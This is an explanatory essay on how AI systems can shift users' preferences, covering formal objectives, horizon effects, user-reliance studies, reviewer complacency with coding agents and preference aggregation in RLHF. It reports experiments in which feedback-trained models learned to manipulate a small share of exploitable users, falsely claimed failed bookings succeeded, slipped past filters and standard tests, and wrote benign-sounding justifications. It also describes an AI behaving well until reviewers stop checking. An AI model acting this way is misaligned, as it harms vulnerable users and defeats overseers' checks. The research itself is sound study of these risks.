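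| Objective | Whose wants score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final | The person at the end | Convert him | Push him towards poetry |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Push him towards poetry |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the AI | Leave him alone | Push him towards poetry |
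| Myopic | The current person, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Push him towards poetry |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Constrained real-time | The person at that step, but the AI may not affect how their wants develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, none of whom may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

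The first six can all reward influence that the person has good reason to object to. Final scoring is the most permissive, because it ignores what anyone thought beforehand. It favours converting Bob even if there is only one step, since converted Bob gives the push 100 and ordinary Bob gives being left alone only 10. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of applying RLHF to language models resembles final scoring. A rater judges an answer after reading all of it, so the model gains from any flattery or air of authority that wins the rater over along the way. (The comparison depends on treating each word as a step. If each step is a whole reply, RLHF looks more like the myopic objective.)

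Natural-shifts scoring judges the AI by the wants people would have developed without it. An AI scored this way pushes Derek towards poetry because he would have kept his ambition if left alone. The privileged objective covers proposals to serve a corrected version of the person, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Someone has to decide which version is correct, and if a designer picks the ambitious Derek, the AI makes him miserable again.

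The last two objectives avoid these outcomes but often favour doing nothing. Constrained real-time scoring rules out all influence, including the kind people want from a tutor. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues also propose, allows influence if every version of the person rates the AI's policy at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. Ordinary Bob rejects every policy that involves pushing, so only inaction passes.

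It's also debatable whether inaction deserves this special status. Converted Bob rates inaction at −100, but he has no way to overrule it under ParetoUD. For some systems, inaction is hard even to define. A news feed, for example, has to show something.

Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has energy, she rates a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a formula that uses only these numbers must give the same result for both, so the designer needs other information to distinguish the two cases.

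### Which changes are legitimate

Whether a change is legitimate may depend on how it comes about. Converting Bob presumably means giving him false beliefs, while Diana only has to get off the sofa. Carroll and colleagues draw on philosophers who have studied when it is legitimate to change someone's wants. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by their own judgement afterwards. Converting Bob passes that test. Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge can itself cause the person to approve of it, and suggested that the person should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it happens.

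Pettigrew's test protects Bob, and also Derek, who approves before becoming a poet but not after. Whether it lets the AI nudge Diana depends on what counts as her view beforehand. Pettigrew asks about people's overall values, which give some weight to what they want at other times. Diana might not feel like exercising and still agree, overall, that the nudge is good for her. ParetoUD extends his test from a single nudge to a whole policy, but it uses the ratings without adjusting them, so her refusal on the sofa is enough to stop the AI.

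Some philosophers, including Paul, doubt that anyone can choose rationally whether to become a different person, because the standards for judging the choice change too. Pettigrew responds by taking a weighted average of what the person's different selves want. Carroll and colleagues consider this a significant step forward but don't see how to choose the weights. If someone revises the weights at every decision, even reasonable ones could lead to inconsistent plans.

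People also have wants about their own wants, as when a smoker wants to stop wanting cigarettes. The economist David George built a theory of welfare on such second-order preferences, and they seem especially relevant to AI influence. Carroll and colleagues' model can represent them only indirectly, because its reward functions rate the AI's actions and not the change from one self to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding ratings of that change, which would separate ordinary Bob's objection to being converted from his objection to the content.

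No objective worked in every example, but Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic. People often manage to help friends whose wants are changing, even though they have no general theory of whose wants count.

### Why a shorter horizon is only a partial remedy

The AI left Bob alone over two steps and converted him over three, which suggests limiting how far ahead it plans. A short horizon does rule out kinds of influence that take many steps, and it leaves less time to recover the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for real-time scoring when someone has two possible cognitive states and can't return from the second to the first. If the average rating per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, influence becomes the best policy once the horizon is long enough. (The proof also assumes that nothing happens by chance.)

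But a short horizon can leave out the later harm from influence. Clickbait gets more clicks at first but later makes users disillusioned with the site. A recommender that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A longer horizon could also let a recommender learn how to get people addicted, which takes more than one step.

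The incentive can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the rewards eventually becoming negative. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who shortened the horizon from 20 steps to 10 to prevent influence would create an incentive for it.

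It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video site chooses each recommendation to maximise predicted watch time for the whole session, as YouTube did in 2016. The program picks one video at a time, but its prediction includes the time people will spend on later videos. Each time the site retrains the program on the latest results, the program accounts better for what follows each choice. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough predictions, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as explicit long-term planning. Prediction errors and changing audiences probably weaken this effect in practice.

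### Training on feedback from exploitable users

Bob's AI knew exactly how he would react, whereas a real system would have to discover such strategies in training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether it would. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users, in four settings:

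| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage the desire |
| Booking | Not hearing about errors in a booking tool whose output they couldn't see | To say that a failed booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Later replies, after trying something harmful and enjoying it | To leave out the risks so that more users tried it |
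| Politics | Agreement with their views | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and similar training also increased it in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Most of these settings don't involve changing what anyone wants. The booking problem, like the hidden installation error, comes from limited observation. In the therapy and politics settings, the conversation lasts a single turn and the user already likes what the model learns to say. The model gains by changing what the user goes on to do only in the advice setting, which Williams and colleagues describe as unrealistic. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training leads models to find people's weaknesses than that it leads them to change people's wants.

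At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of these exploitable users in the therapy setting to as little as 2%. Each conversation began with background on the user, which suggested that exploitable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and give everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background didn't call the exploitable users gullible.

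Such targeting is hard to detect by sampling. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect it either, since the trained model scored no differently from the original when 2% of users were exploitable.

One of the two main remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. But they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the model was safer.

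The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini screen conversations and remove problematic ones before training. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of the screen was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they were sure about going to New York in this weather. In the therapy and politics settings, the screen recognised most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them from the borderline cases that got through.

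When Williams and colleagues let a model trained in the therapy setting write out its reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. A reviewer who relied on that reasoning could still mistake manipulation for concern for the user.

Simulated feedback can show that training of this kind finds and targets any exploitable users, but not how many real users would reward harmful replies, how long they would stay pleased, or whether their wants would change. Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users sometimes reward the wrong thing, which is plausible. They cite the 2024 experiments by Wen and others as evidence from real people, but those experiments tested whether evaluators could tell right answers from wrong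 ones, so they also reveal little about changing wants.

The experiments leave the theory about long horizons largely untested. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the models were not much more harmful than with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

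### Governing how wants change

If an AI will affect people's wants whatever it does, a designer could try to make those changes good. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose treating alignment as the problem of governing how preferences change. They describe preferences as having layers, with passing urges at the bottom, then practical goals and commitments, then a person's identity, and abstract values at the top. All the layers can change, but at different speeds.

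They also review evidence that people partly construct their preferences as they go. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes it by its survival rate rather than its death rate, even if the odds are the same. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak.

Kanwal and Tran think an AI should help people's values develop coherently, on good evidence and in ways they endorse on reflection. It should also limit manipulation and leave people better able to act when the future is uncertain. Kanwal and Tran argue that influence isn't always an intrusion, since schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences on purpose.

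The requirement of good evidence would distinguish Bob from Diana, which none of the eight objectives could do from the ratings alone. But someone still has to interpret the requirements, and a public health official and a smoker may disagree about what the smoker would endorse on reflection. Kanwal and Tran's proposal better describes what a designer has to decide, but it leaves the decision to the designer or to someone with more right to make it.

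### Goals that people haven't formed yet

Derek knew what he wanted at the start, but people who come to an AI without well-formed goals have no definite standard for judging it. If someone brings a vague idea for an essay and the AI writes the whole thing straight away, they miss the chance to work out what to argue first. They may then spend longer revising, or settle for an essay they would not have chosen to write.

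Drafting an argument for someone can also change what they want. If people come to value what they have chosen, especially when their preferences were weak, accepting the AI's draft could make its argument feel like their own. A thumbs-up at the end would then be poor evidence that the AI had found the goal the user would have formed without the draft.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so ParetoUD lets the AI persuade Taylor to pursue either career. But it breaks the tie arbitrarily, so an implementation detail could determine Taylor's career. Helping Taylor compare the two careers would seem better, but the example doesn't include that action. A designer who expects people to have unformed goals should make sure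 that the AI can ask questions and offer rough alternatives, and that its score doesn't penalise the AI for the extra time these take.

### What assistance games can and can't guarantee

Whether an AI that keeps learning from a person can keep up with their changing wants depends on what causes the changes. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) show this in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In their repeated version of the assistance game, the human acts first in each round and the assistant responds. The human's want can differ in every round, but the sequence of wants is fixed before play begins.

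Under that condition, they give efficient learning methods for both players. In the long run, the pair's average reward reaches at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. (The exact share is 1 − 1/e, and no efficient method can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.)

The guarantee fails if the next want can depend on what has happened so far. Suppose there are ten possible wants, the human has nine signals, and the pair scores a point when the assistant identifies the want. For each signal, the assistant can pick at most one want more than half the time. Nine signals can therefore cover at most nine wants, so the assistant identifies at least one want no more than half the time. An adversary who knows how the pair has been playing can choose such a want in every round and hold their average score to at most 0.5 points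 per round.

A fixed code chosen in hindsight to leave out the rarest want would have scored at least 0.9, because that want comes up in at most a tenth of the rounds. The pair falls further behind even 63% of that score, about 0.57, with every round.

Real people don't choose their wants to defeat their assistant, and a gentler pattern of change might still be learnable. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' result means that a proof about changing wants doesn't automatically cover wants that the AI helps to change. Their positive result also scores each round by what the person wants in that round. This is harmless when the AI can't affect the sequence of wants, but when it can, this scoring gives it a reason to change what Bob wants.

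### When it is acceptable to assume fixed wants

The assumption is reasonable when the AI has little opportunity to change how the person will rate its work, or when changing the person wouldn't raise its score. A program that calculates someone's tax bill meets both conditions if its developers score it by whether the answer is correct.

The number of times the AI affects the person before the last rating matters more than the hours it spends working. A coding agent that works alone for a day has fewer chances to change what the person wants than a companion chatbot that someone talks to for ten minutes every evening. But a short task isn't necessarily safe, because clickbait needs only one step, and Williams and colleagues' therapy conversations lasted one turn.

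The more optimisation pressure a system is under, the more likely it is to find a way to exploit people. Picking the best of a few drafts applies far less pressure than training on thousands of rated conversations. Even so, a small model found harmful strategies within a few rounds of training, so a developer who trains on user ratings shouldn't assume the pressure is too low to produce them.

The source of the feedback is probably the easiest of the three to control. If a program scores code by running tests, a coding assistant gains no reward by making its user easier to please. Paid raters are riskier, since a model can learn to exploit weaknesses that most of them share, though it usually can't tailor its answers to a particular rater. Ratings from users carry the most risk, because the model can learn about each user from the conversation and tailor its answers to them. Independent scoring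 removes the reward for changing people but doesn't prevent side effects. An assistant scored only on working code could still gradually make a programmer care less about understanding the code.

Before assuming that a user's wants are fixed, a designer can list the changes in the user that the AI could plausibly cause and recalculate the AI's score after each one. If any change raises the score, the AI has an incentive to cause it, and the model of the user needs at least two cognitive states. In therapy and teaching, the purpose is to change the person, so a model with fixed wants can't describe success. Designers of those systems have to say which changes count as improvements, and they should ask the people concerned both before the AI starts and afterwards.

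## Modelling how people adapt to an AI over time

Designers need to know how real people change when they use an AI for weeks or months before assuming that a user stays the same. People may change what they want, how closely they check the AI, how well they work without it, and how they deliberately instruct or rate it. These changes can look identical in a usage log, so each needs its own measure. For example, a programmer who stops editing an assistant's code may have come to like its style, stopped reading it, lost the ability to improve it, or decided that small edits teach the assistant the wrong lesson.

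| What changes | A measure that isolates it | A tempting substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | The same question before and after, in randomly assigned groups | How often people use the AI |
| Trust and checking | The share of actions people inspect, and of planted errors they catch | How often people approve |
| Skill | A test without the AI | Performance with the AI |
| Deliberate instructions and ratings | Choices when people think the AI is learning from them, and when they don't | The choices alone |

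### Preferences after days or weeks of conversation

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a 28-day trial they ran with OpenAI. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose to talk to a human.

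| Assigned conversations | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All 981 participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The non-personal group's preferences hardly changed, so daily use alone didn't shift preferences towards AI. The free-choice group shifted towards AI nearly as far as the group told to discuss personal matters, although emotional support made up only 9.6% of its conversations, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. This matters to designers because free choice is the closest of the three conditions to ordinary use.

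The overall shifts are small, at 0.12 standard deviations each. The groups also started at different levels despite random assignment, though the researchers adjusted for this. They analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, excluding those who missed daily tasks or barely used the chatbot. The result therefore describes people who kept participating, and it concerns whom they said they would choose rather than whom they turned to.

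It's also unclear whether people's wants changed or only their beliefs. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had 944 people discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. People who talked to the AI also found it more supportive than they had expected. They may have wanted support all along and learned that an AI could provide it. If so, their preference for AI should fade when its support gets worse, whereas a changed want could persist.

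The AI's manner also matters. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,364 Americans over three weeks. Some had no conversations with an AI. The others discussed personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship, in twelve conversations with a chatbot that either agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them.

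People with the agreeable chatbot were still less willing to ask it for advice than to ask friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations). They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating their satisfaction 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (0.20 standard deviations), but they spent no less time with other people.

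The difference in advice-seeking appeared early and persisted, so a model in which each conversation adds the same amount would predict too large a change over a year. But the measure of how well people felt the AI understood them kept rising. The chatbot kept no memory between conversations, so this can't have happened because it was learning about them.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found a similar pattern when they tested memory directly. Over five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. For one group the chatbot had no information about them, for another it had summaries of their earlier conversations, and for the third it had a profile from a survey. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, found it more useful and became more willing to follow its advice. Personalisation made no significant difference to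 closeness or usefulness. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure mattered more. However, the study had no comparison group that didn't talk to an AI, so answering the same questions five days in a row might explain part of the rise.

Two of the study's results are hard for simple models to explain. People reported sharing equally personal information in every group, but the number of personal details in their messages rose faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, a difference that a model fitted to the survey answers would miss. People also became less comfortable asking other humans for advice, except in the survey-profile group, who stayed as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. Giving a chatbot more information about its users therefore doesn't always draw them further away from other people.

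### Changes over months and years

Trials rarely last long enough to show what happens over years, and the people in usage records come and go. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by analysing about 140,000 messages from the chat histories of 52 volunteers, dating from December 2022 to August 2026. Among personal questions, the paper separates requests for a verdict ("Does this text mean that she is upset?") from requests for help with thinking, such as asking for several ways to read the text.

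The share of requests for a verdict rose over the period. New people also entered the data, so Cheng and colleagues compared each person's messages with their own earlier ones. The odds that someone asking a personal question wanted a verdict still rose by about 40% a year. This shows that individuals changed, but not why. Chatbots improved greatly over those years, and relying more on a better adviser can be sensible. Participants also underestimated how often they asked for verdicts, so asking users how they have adapted won't work well. Many participants were unhappy when they saw the figures.

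A much larger study couldn't follow individuals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really theirs, or with actions that go against their values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

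In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase also occurred within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics doesn't fully explain it. People may have become more willing to confide in the AI, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations. Users may also have had fewer basic failures to complain about as models improved, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these causes, and the trend isn't evidence that any particular user became more dependent.

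Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with disempowerment potential. Ratings were well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often with regret, but still above average where they showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. A designer can expect users to give an AI low ratings for harm they notice, but users whom the AI has misled may keep rating it highly.

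### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Coding agents give a clearer view of trust, because users make many small decisions about whether to let the agent act. In early 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked permission for each action by default, but users could let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users fully auto-approved actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

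Anthropic attributes this to people learning a better way to supervise. A new user approves each step and so has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of vigilance, because someone can interrupt often for other reasons and still overlook a dangerous command. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic adds that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

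The rise in auto-approval might reflect which users stayed, rather than any change in their habits. Suppose 1,000 people sign up, of whom 200 always auto-approve and 800 never do. If 150 of the first group and 200 of the second are still active after 750 sessions, the auto-approval rate has risen from 20% to 43%. Anthropic's figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and appeared in February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily probably differed from the typical new user from the start.

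Auto-approval may rise with experience partly because of who keeps using the product. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) makes this explanation more likely. In about 400,000 sessions, each instruction from a user whom Claude rated as an expert in the task led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with 5 for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. If people who give up on sessions are also more likely to give up on the product, those who remain will tend to delegate more. Anthropic could measure how much of the rise this explains by plotting auto-approval only for people who reached 750 sessions, starting from their first.

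Planted errors are a more direct test of complacency. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

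The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. The fall within sessions is evidence of complacency only if testers who saw the command late were otherwise like those who saw it early. The two groups may have differed, because testers who click through quickly reach 50 requests sooner. Even so, 17% is a low starting point for a safeguard that depends on people reading what they approve.

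Approval rates are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless. Users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they save their attention for larger decisions or have stronger opinions about plans. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most permission requests with an automated check by default for most individual subscribers and small teams, after tests in which the check blocked 89% of dangerous commands. A model of someone who approves every action is therefore already out of date for these users.

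People can also keep trusting an AI after it stops being accurate. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Bassignana and colleagues, 2026), 917 people answered questions about short videos, some with help from an AI. For one group, the AI was accurate for two rounds and then gave false answers in the third. In that round, people in this group who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video got about 20% of answers right, 29 to 32 percentage points lower than people without an AI who had also skipped it. Among people who had watched it, the gap was only 5 to 9 points. Confidence barely differed between the groups. No group had a deceptive AI from the start, so the experiment can't show how much of this trust came from the two accurate rounds.

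### Writing a falling rate of checking into a model

A designer includes adaptation in a model by adding a variable for the person's current state, a rule for how that state changes and a rule for how it affects behaviour. The account of changing wants did this, using cognitive states as the variable. For a reviewer checking an AI's actions, the state can simply be n, the number of uneventful actions since the reviewer last found a problem.

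Suppose a reviewer starts by checking 90% of an agent's actions, and the rate falls by 2% of its current value after each uneventful one. The chance of checking the next action is

c(n) = 0.9 × 0.98ⁿ

If every check catches a harmful action, the chance of missing one is 1 − c(n):

| Uneventful actions so far | Chance of checking the next one | Chance of missing a harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
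| 25 | 54% | 46% |
| 50 | 33% | 67% |
| 100 | 12% | 88% |

Over the first fifty actions, this reviewer checks 57% on average. A designer who models the reviewer as always checking at that rate would expect them to miss 43% of harmful actions at any point. But if a harmful action comes right after those fifty, the chance of missing it is 67%, so the fixed model is most misleading about an AI that behaves well until people stop checking. Missed errors make the problem worse, because the reviewer experiences them as uneventful actions.

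The testers' results are roughly compatible with this rule. It predicts that fifty uneventful actions cut the rate to 36% of its starting value, and the testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5%, or 29% of its starting value. But almost any falling curve can fit two points. The results also don't separate how often the testers checked a command from how often they recognised the danger in it. They might have read 17% of the commands and understood the danger every time, or read 90% and understood it about one time in five.

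The rule is also unlikely to hold for long. If nothing eventful happened, the reviewer would make only about 45 checks in total, even over thousands of actions. A more realistic version might have the rate level off at 10%. The checking rate would then be 39% after 50 actions and 11% after 200, compared with 33% and 2% under the original rule. Long sessions are therefore much better than short ones for telling the two versions apart.

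To fit such a rule, researchers would need a record of which actions each reviewer opened, along with harmless planted errors at random points. Several results would refute it:

- The rate recovers after a lunch break, although the reviewer has found no new problem. That would suggest tiredness rather than trust.
- Each reviewer's rate drops in one step, perhaps on discovering the button that approves everything. Averaging over reviewers who do this at different times would still produce a smooth curve.
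- The decline disappears when researchers compare each reviewer only with themselves, which would mean that careful reviewers had left.
- The rate stays the same after the reviewer catches an error. The rule says that n returns to zero and checking jumps back to 90%.

Even a rule that fits well doesn't show that the reviewer is making a mistake. Suppose they begin by estimating that 10% of actions contain an error, and are about as confident as if they had seen one error in ten actions. After they check fifty more actions and find no errors, a sensible estimate is one in sixty, or 1.7%. If a check takes one minute and a missed error wastes 30 minutes, checking saves three minutes on average at first but only half a minute later, so it is no longer worth the time. Checking an action where an error would waste 600 minutes still saves ten minutes on average.

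A reviewer who is learning should therefore cut routine checks but keep checking risky actions, while a complacent reviewer cuts both kinds of check. By this standard, the testers' low catch rate for clearly dangerous commands looks more like complacency. Learning also requires evidence, so fifty actions that nobody checked don't justify a lower estimate, even if the session felt uneventful.

### Losing a skill or never gaining it

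A supervisor who checks an AI's actions as often as ever can still catch fewer errors if their skill at recognising them declines. If a supervisor checks 90% of actions and recognises 80% of the errors they look at, they catch 72% of errors. If checking falls to 33% and recognition to 60%, they catch about 20%.

The best controlled evidence is about people who are still learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the drop in exam scores. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin,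 2026) reports a similar result for 52 programmers, most of them junior, who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without.

These experiments show people gaining less skill. The evidence that people lose skills they already had is weaker. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the centres could be responsible.

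A designer doesn't need to prevent every loss of skill. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Losing a skill matters for alignment when the plan for catching an AI's mistakes depends on that skill. In that case, the model of the supervisor needs a skill variable that rises with practice and falls without it. The designer can estimate this variable by regularly having supervisors do some of the work unaided.

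### People who adapt on purpose

People also change their behaviour because they know an AI is learning from it. The human in the office-supplies game did this by making one of each item. Many users similarly correct trivial mistakes so that the assistant won't repeat them. An AI that ignores this purpose will greatly overestimate how much the mistakes bothered the users.

When people steer a recommender, they often hide a preference. Suppose someone would enjoy a celebrity gossip video, worth 2 points to them, but expects that watching it will bring three more into their feed, each worth −1 point because it would annoy them. Watching is worth 2 − 3 = −1 point overall, so they skip it. A recommender that treats the skip as dislike stops showing them gossip, although they would have liked one video now and then.

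Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, found that people change their behaviour to influence what a recommender will show them. They gave participants a music player and told them different things about its algorithm. Those told that it learned mainly from likes and dislikes used those buttons about 1.9 times as often as those told that it learned mainly from listening time. Some participants also said that, in everyday life, they ignore things they like so that a recommender won't show them too many.

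In such cases, people's behaviour depends on how they think the system works, even if they are wrong. If the gossip fan's recommender ignores single views, they gave up an enjoyable video for nothing, and the skip is still misleading evidence of their tastes. The designer therefore needs to model the user's beliefs about the AI as well as their tastes. An easier option is to let people say what they mean, for example with a button for watching something without affecting later recommendations. Designers could also compare what people watch with and without the button to see how much they had been steering their recommendations.

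Deliberate adaptation can also make old data misleading after an update. Suppose an assistant writes 400-word replies by default and moves only halfway towards any other length a user requests. A user who wants 300 words learns to ask for 200. If the developer then improves the assistant so that it follows requests exactly, the same user gets replies that are 100 words too short. The user's earlier requests were suited to the old assistant, so the developer should collect new requests for training the next version.

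## Modelling several people with different wants

Developers usually train an AI on judgements from many people, and standard RLHF pools those judgements as if one noisy person had made them all. That works if people disagree only because they make mistakes. If they want different things, the training method also determines how much each person's wants count, and the developer may not notice this.

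Suppose 100 users compare answers A and B. For 55 of them, A is worth 1 point and B is worth nothing. For the other 45, B is worth 10 points and A is worth nothing. If everyone picks their favourite, A wins 55 to 45, even though A is worth 55 points in total and B is worth 450. If everyone is noisily rational with b = 1, the 55 pick A only 73% of the time because they only slightly prefer it, and the 45 almost never pick it. A then gets about 40% of the votes and B wins.

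The winner therefore depends on the assumption about noise. A wins again once b is above about 2.3, because the 55 then pick it more than 91% of the time. The noise helps B only because people who care more make fewer mistakes. If everyone instead pressed the wrong button 10% of the time, A would still win with 54%.

Adding up the values assumes that they share a scale, as with ordinary and converted Bob. If a designer rescaled the values so that each user's favourite was worth 1, A would have the higher total, 55 to 45.

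### Why pooled training works like a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model, commonly the identity of the person judging. Their hypothetical example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on everyone's feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the grant to afford college.

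Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning ranks answers by their *Borda count*, named after an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating a randomly chosen alternative. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores end up in the same order as the actual win rates. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

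With two answers, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote, but with more it can overrule the majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red gets seven pairwise votes (five against green and two against blue), blue gets six and green gets two. Training on these votes favours red, although three of the five people like blue best.

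Red wins only because green is an option. Without green, blue beats red 3 to 2. The votes would be the same if green were a slightly worse paraphrase of red, so adding a near-copy of an answer can make that answer win. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this matters for language models, which produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that have many near-copies, but the designer has to decide how to measure similarity.

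The Borda count isn't obviously a bad rule, since it favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. In the example, nobody ranks red last and two people rank blue last. Critics usually complain that the rule favours bland answers.

Small changes in how developers prepare the data can change the rule. If they replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, the reward model ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win, and blue comes first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of training on preferences contains a collective decision rule, whether or not anyone chose it.

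### Learning a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that preference learning does rank answers by their average value if people's values vary around the average in the same way for every answer, under mild conditions on the shape of that variation. In the grant example, the variation is not the same for every answer, because information about the grant matters a great deal to some students and hardly at all to others.

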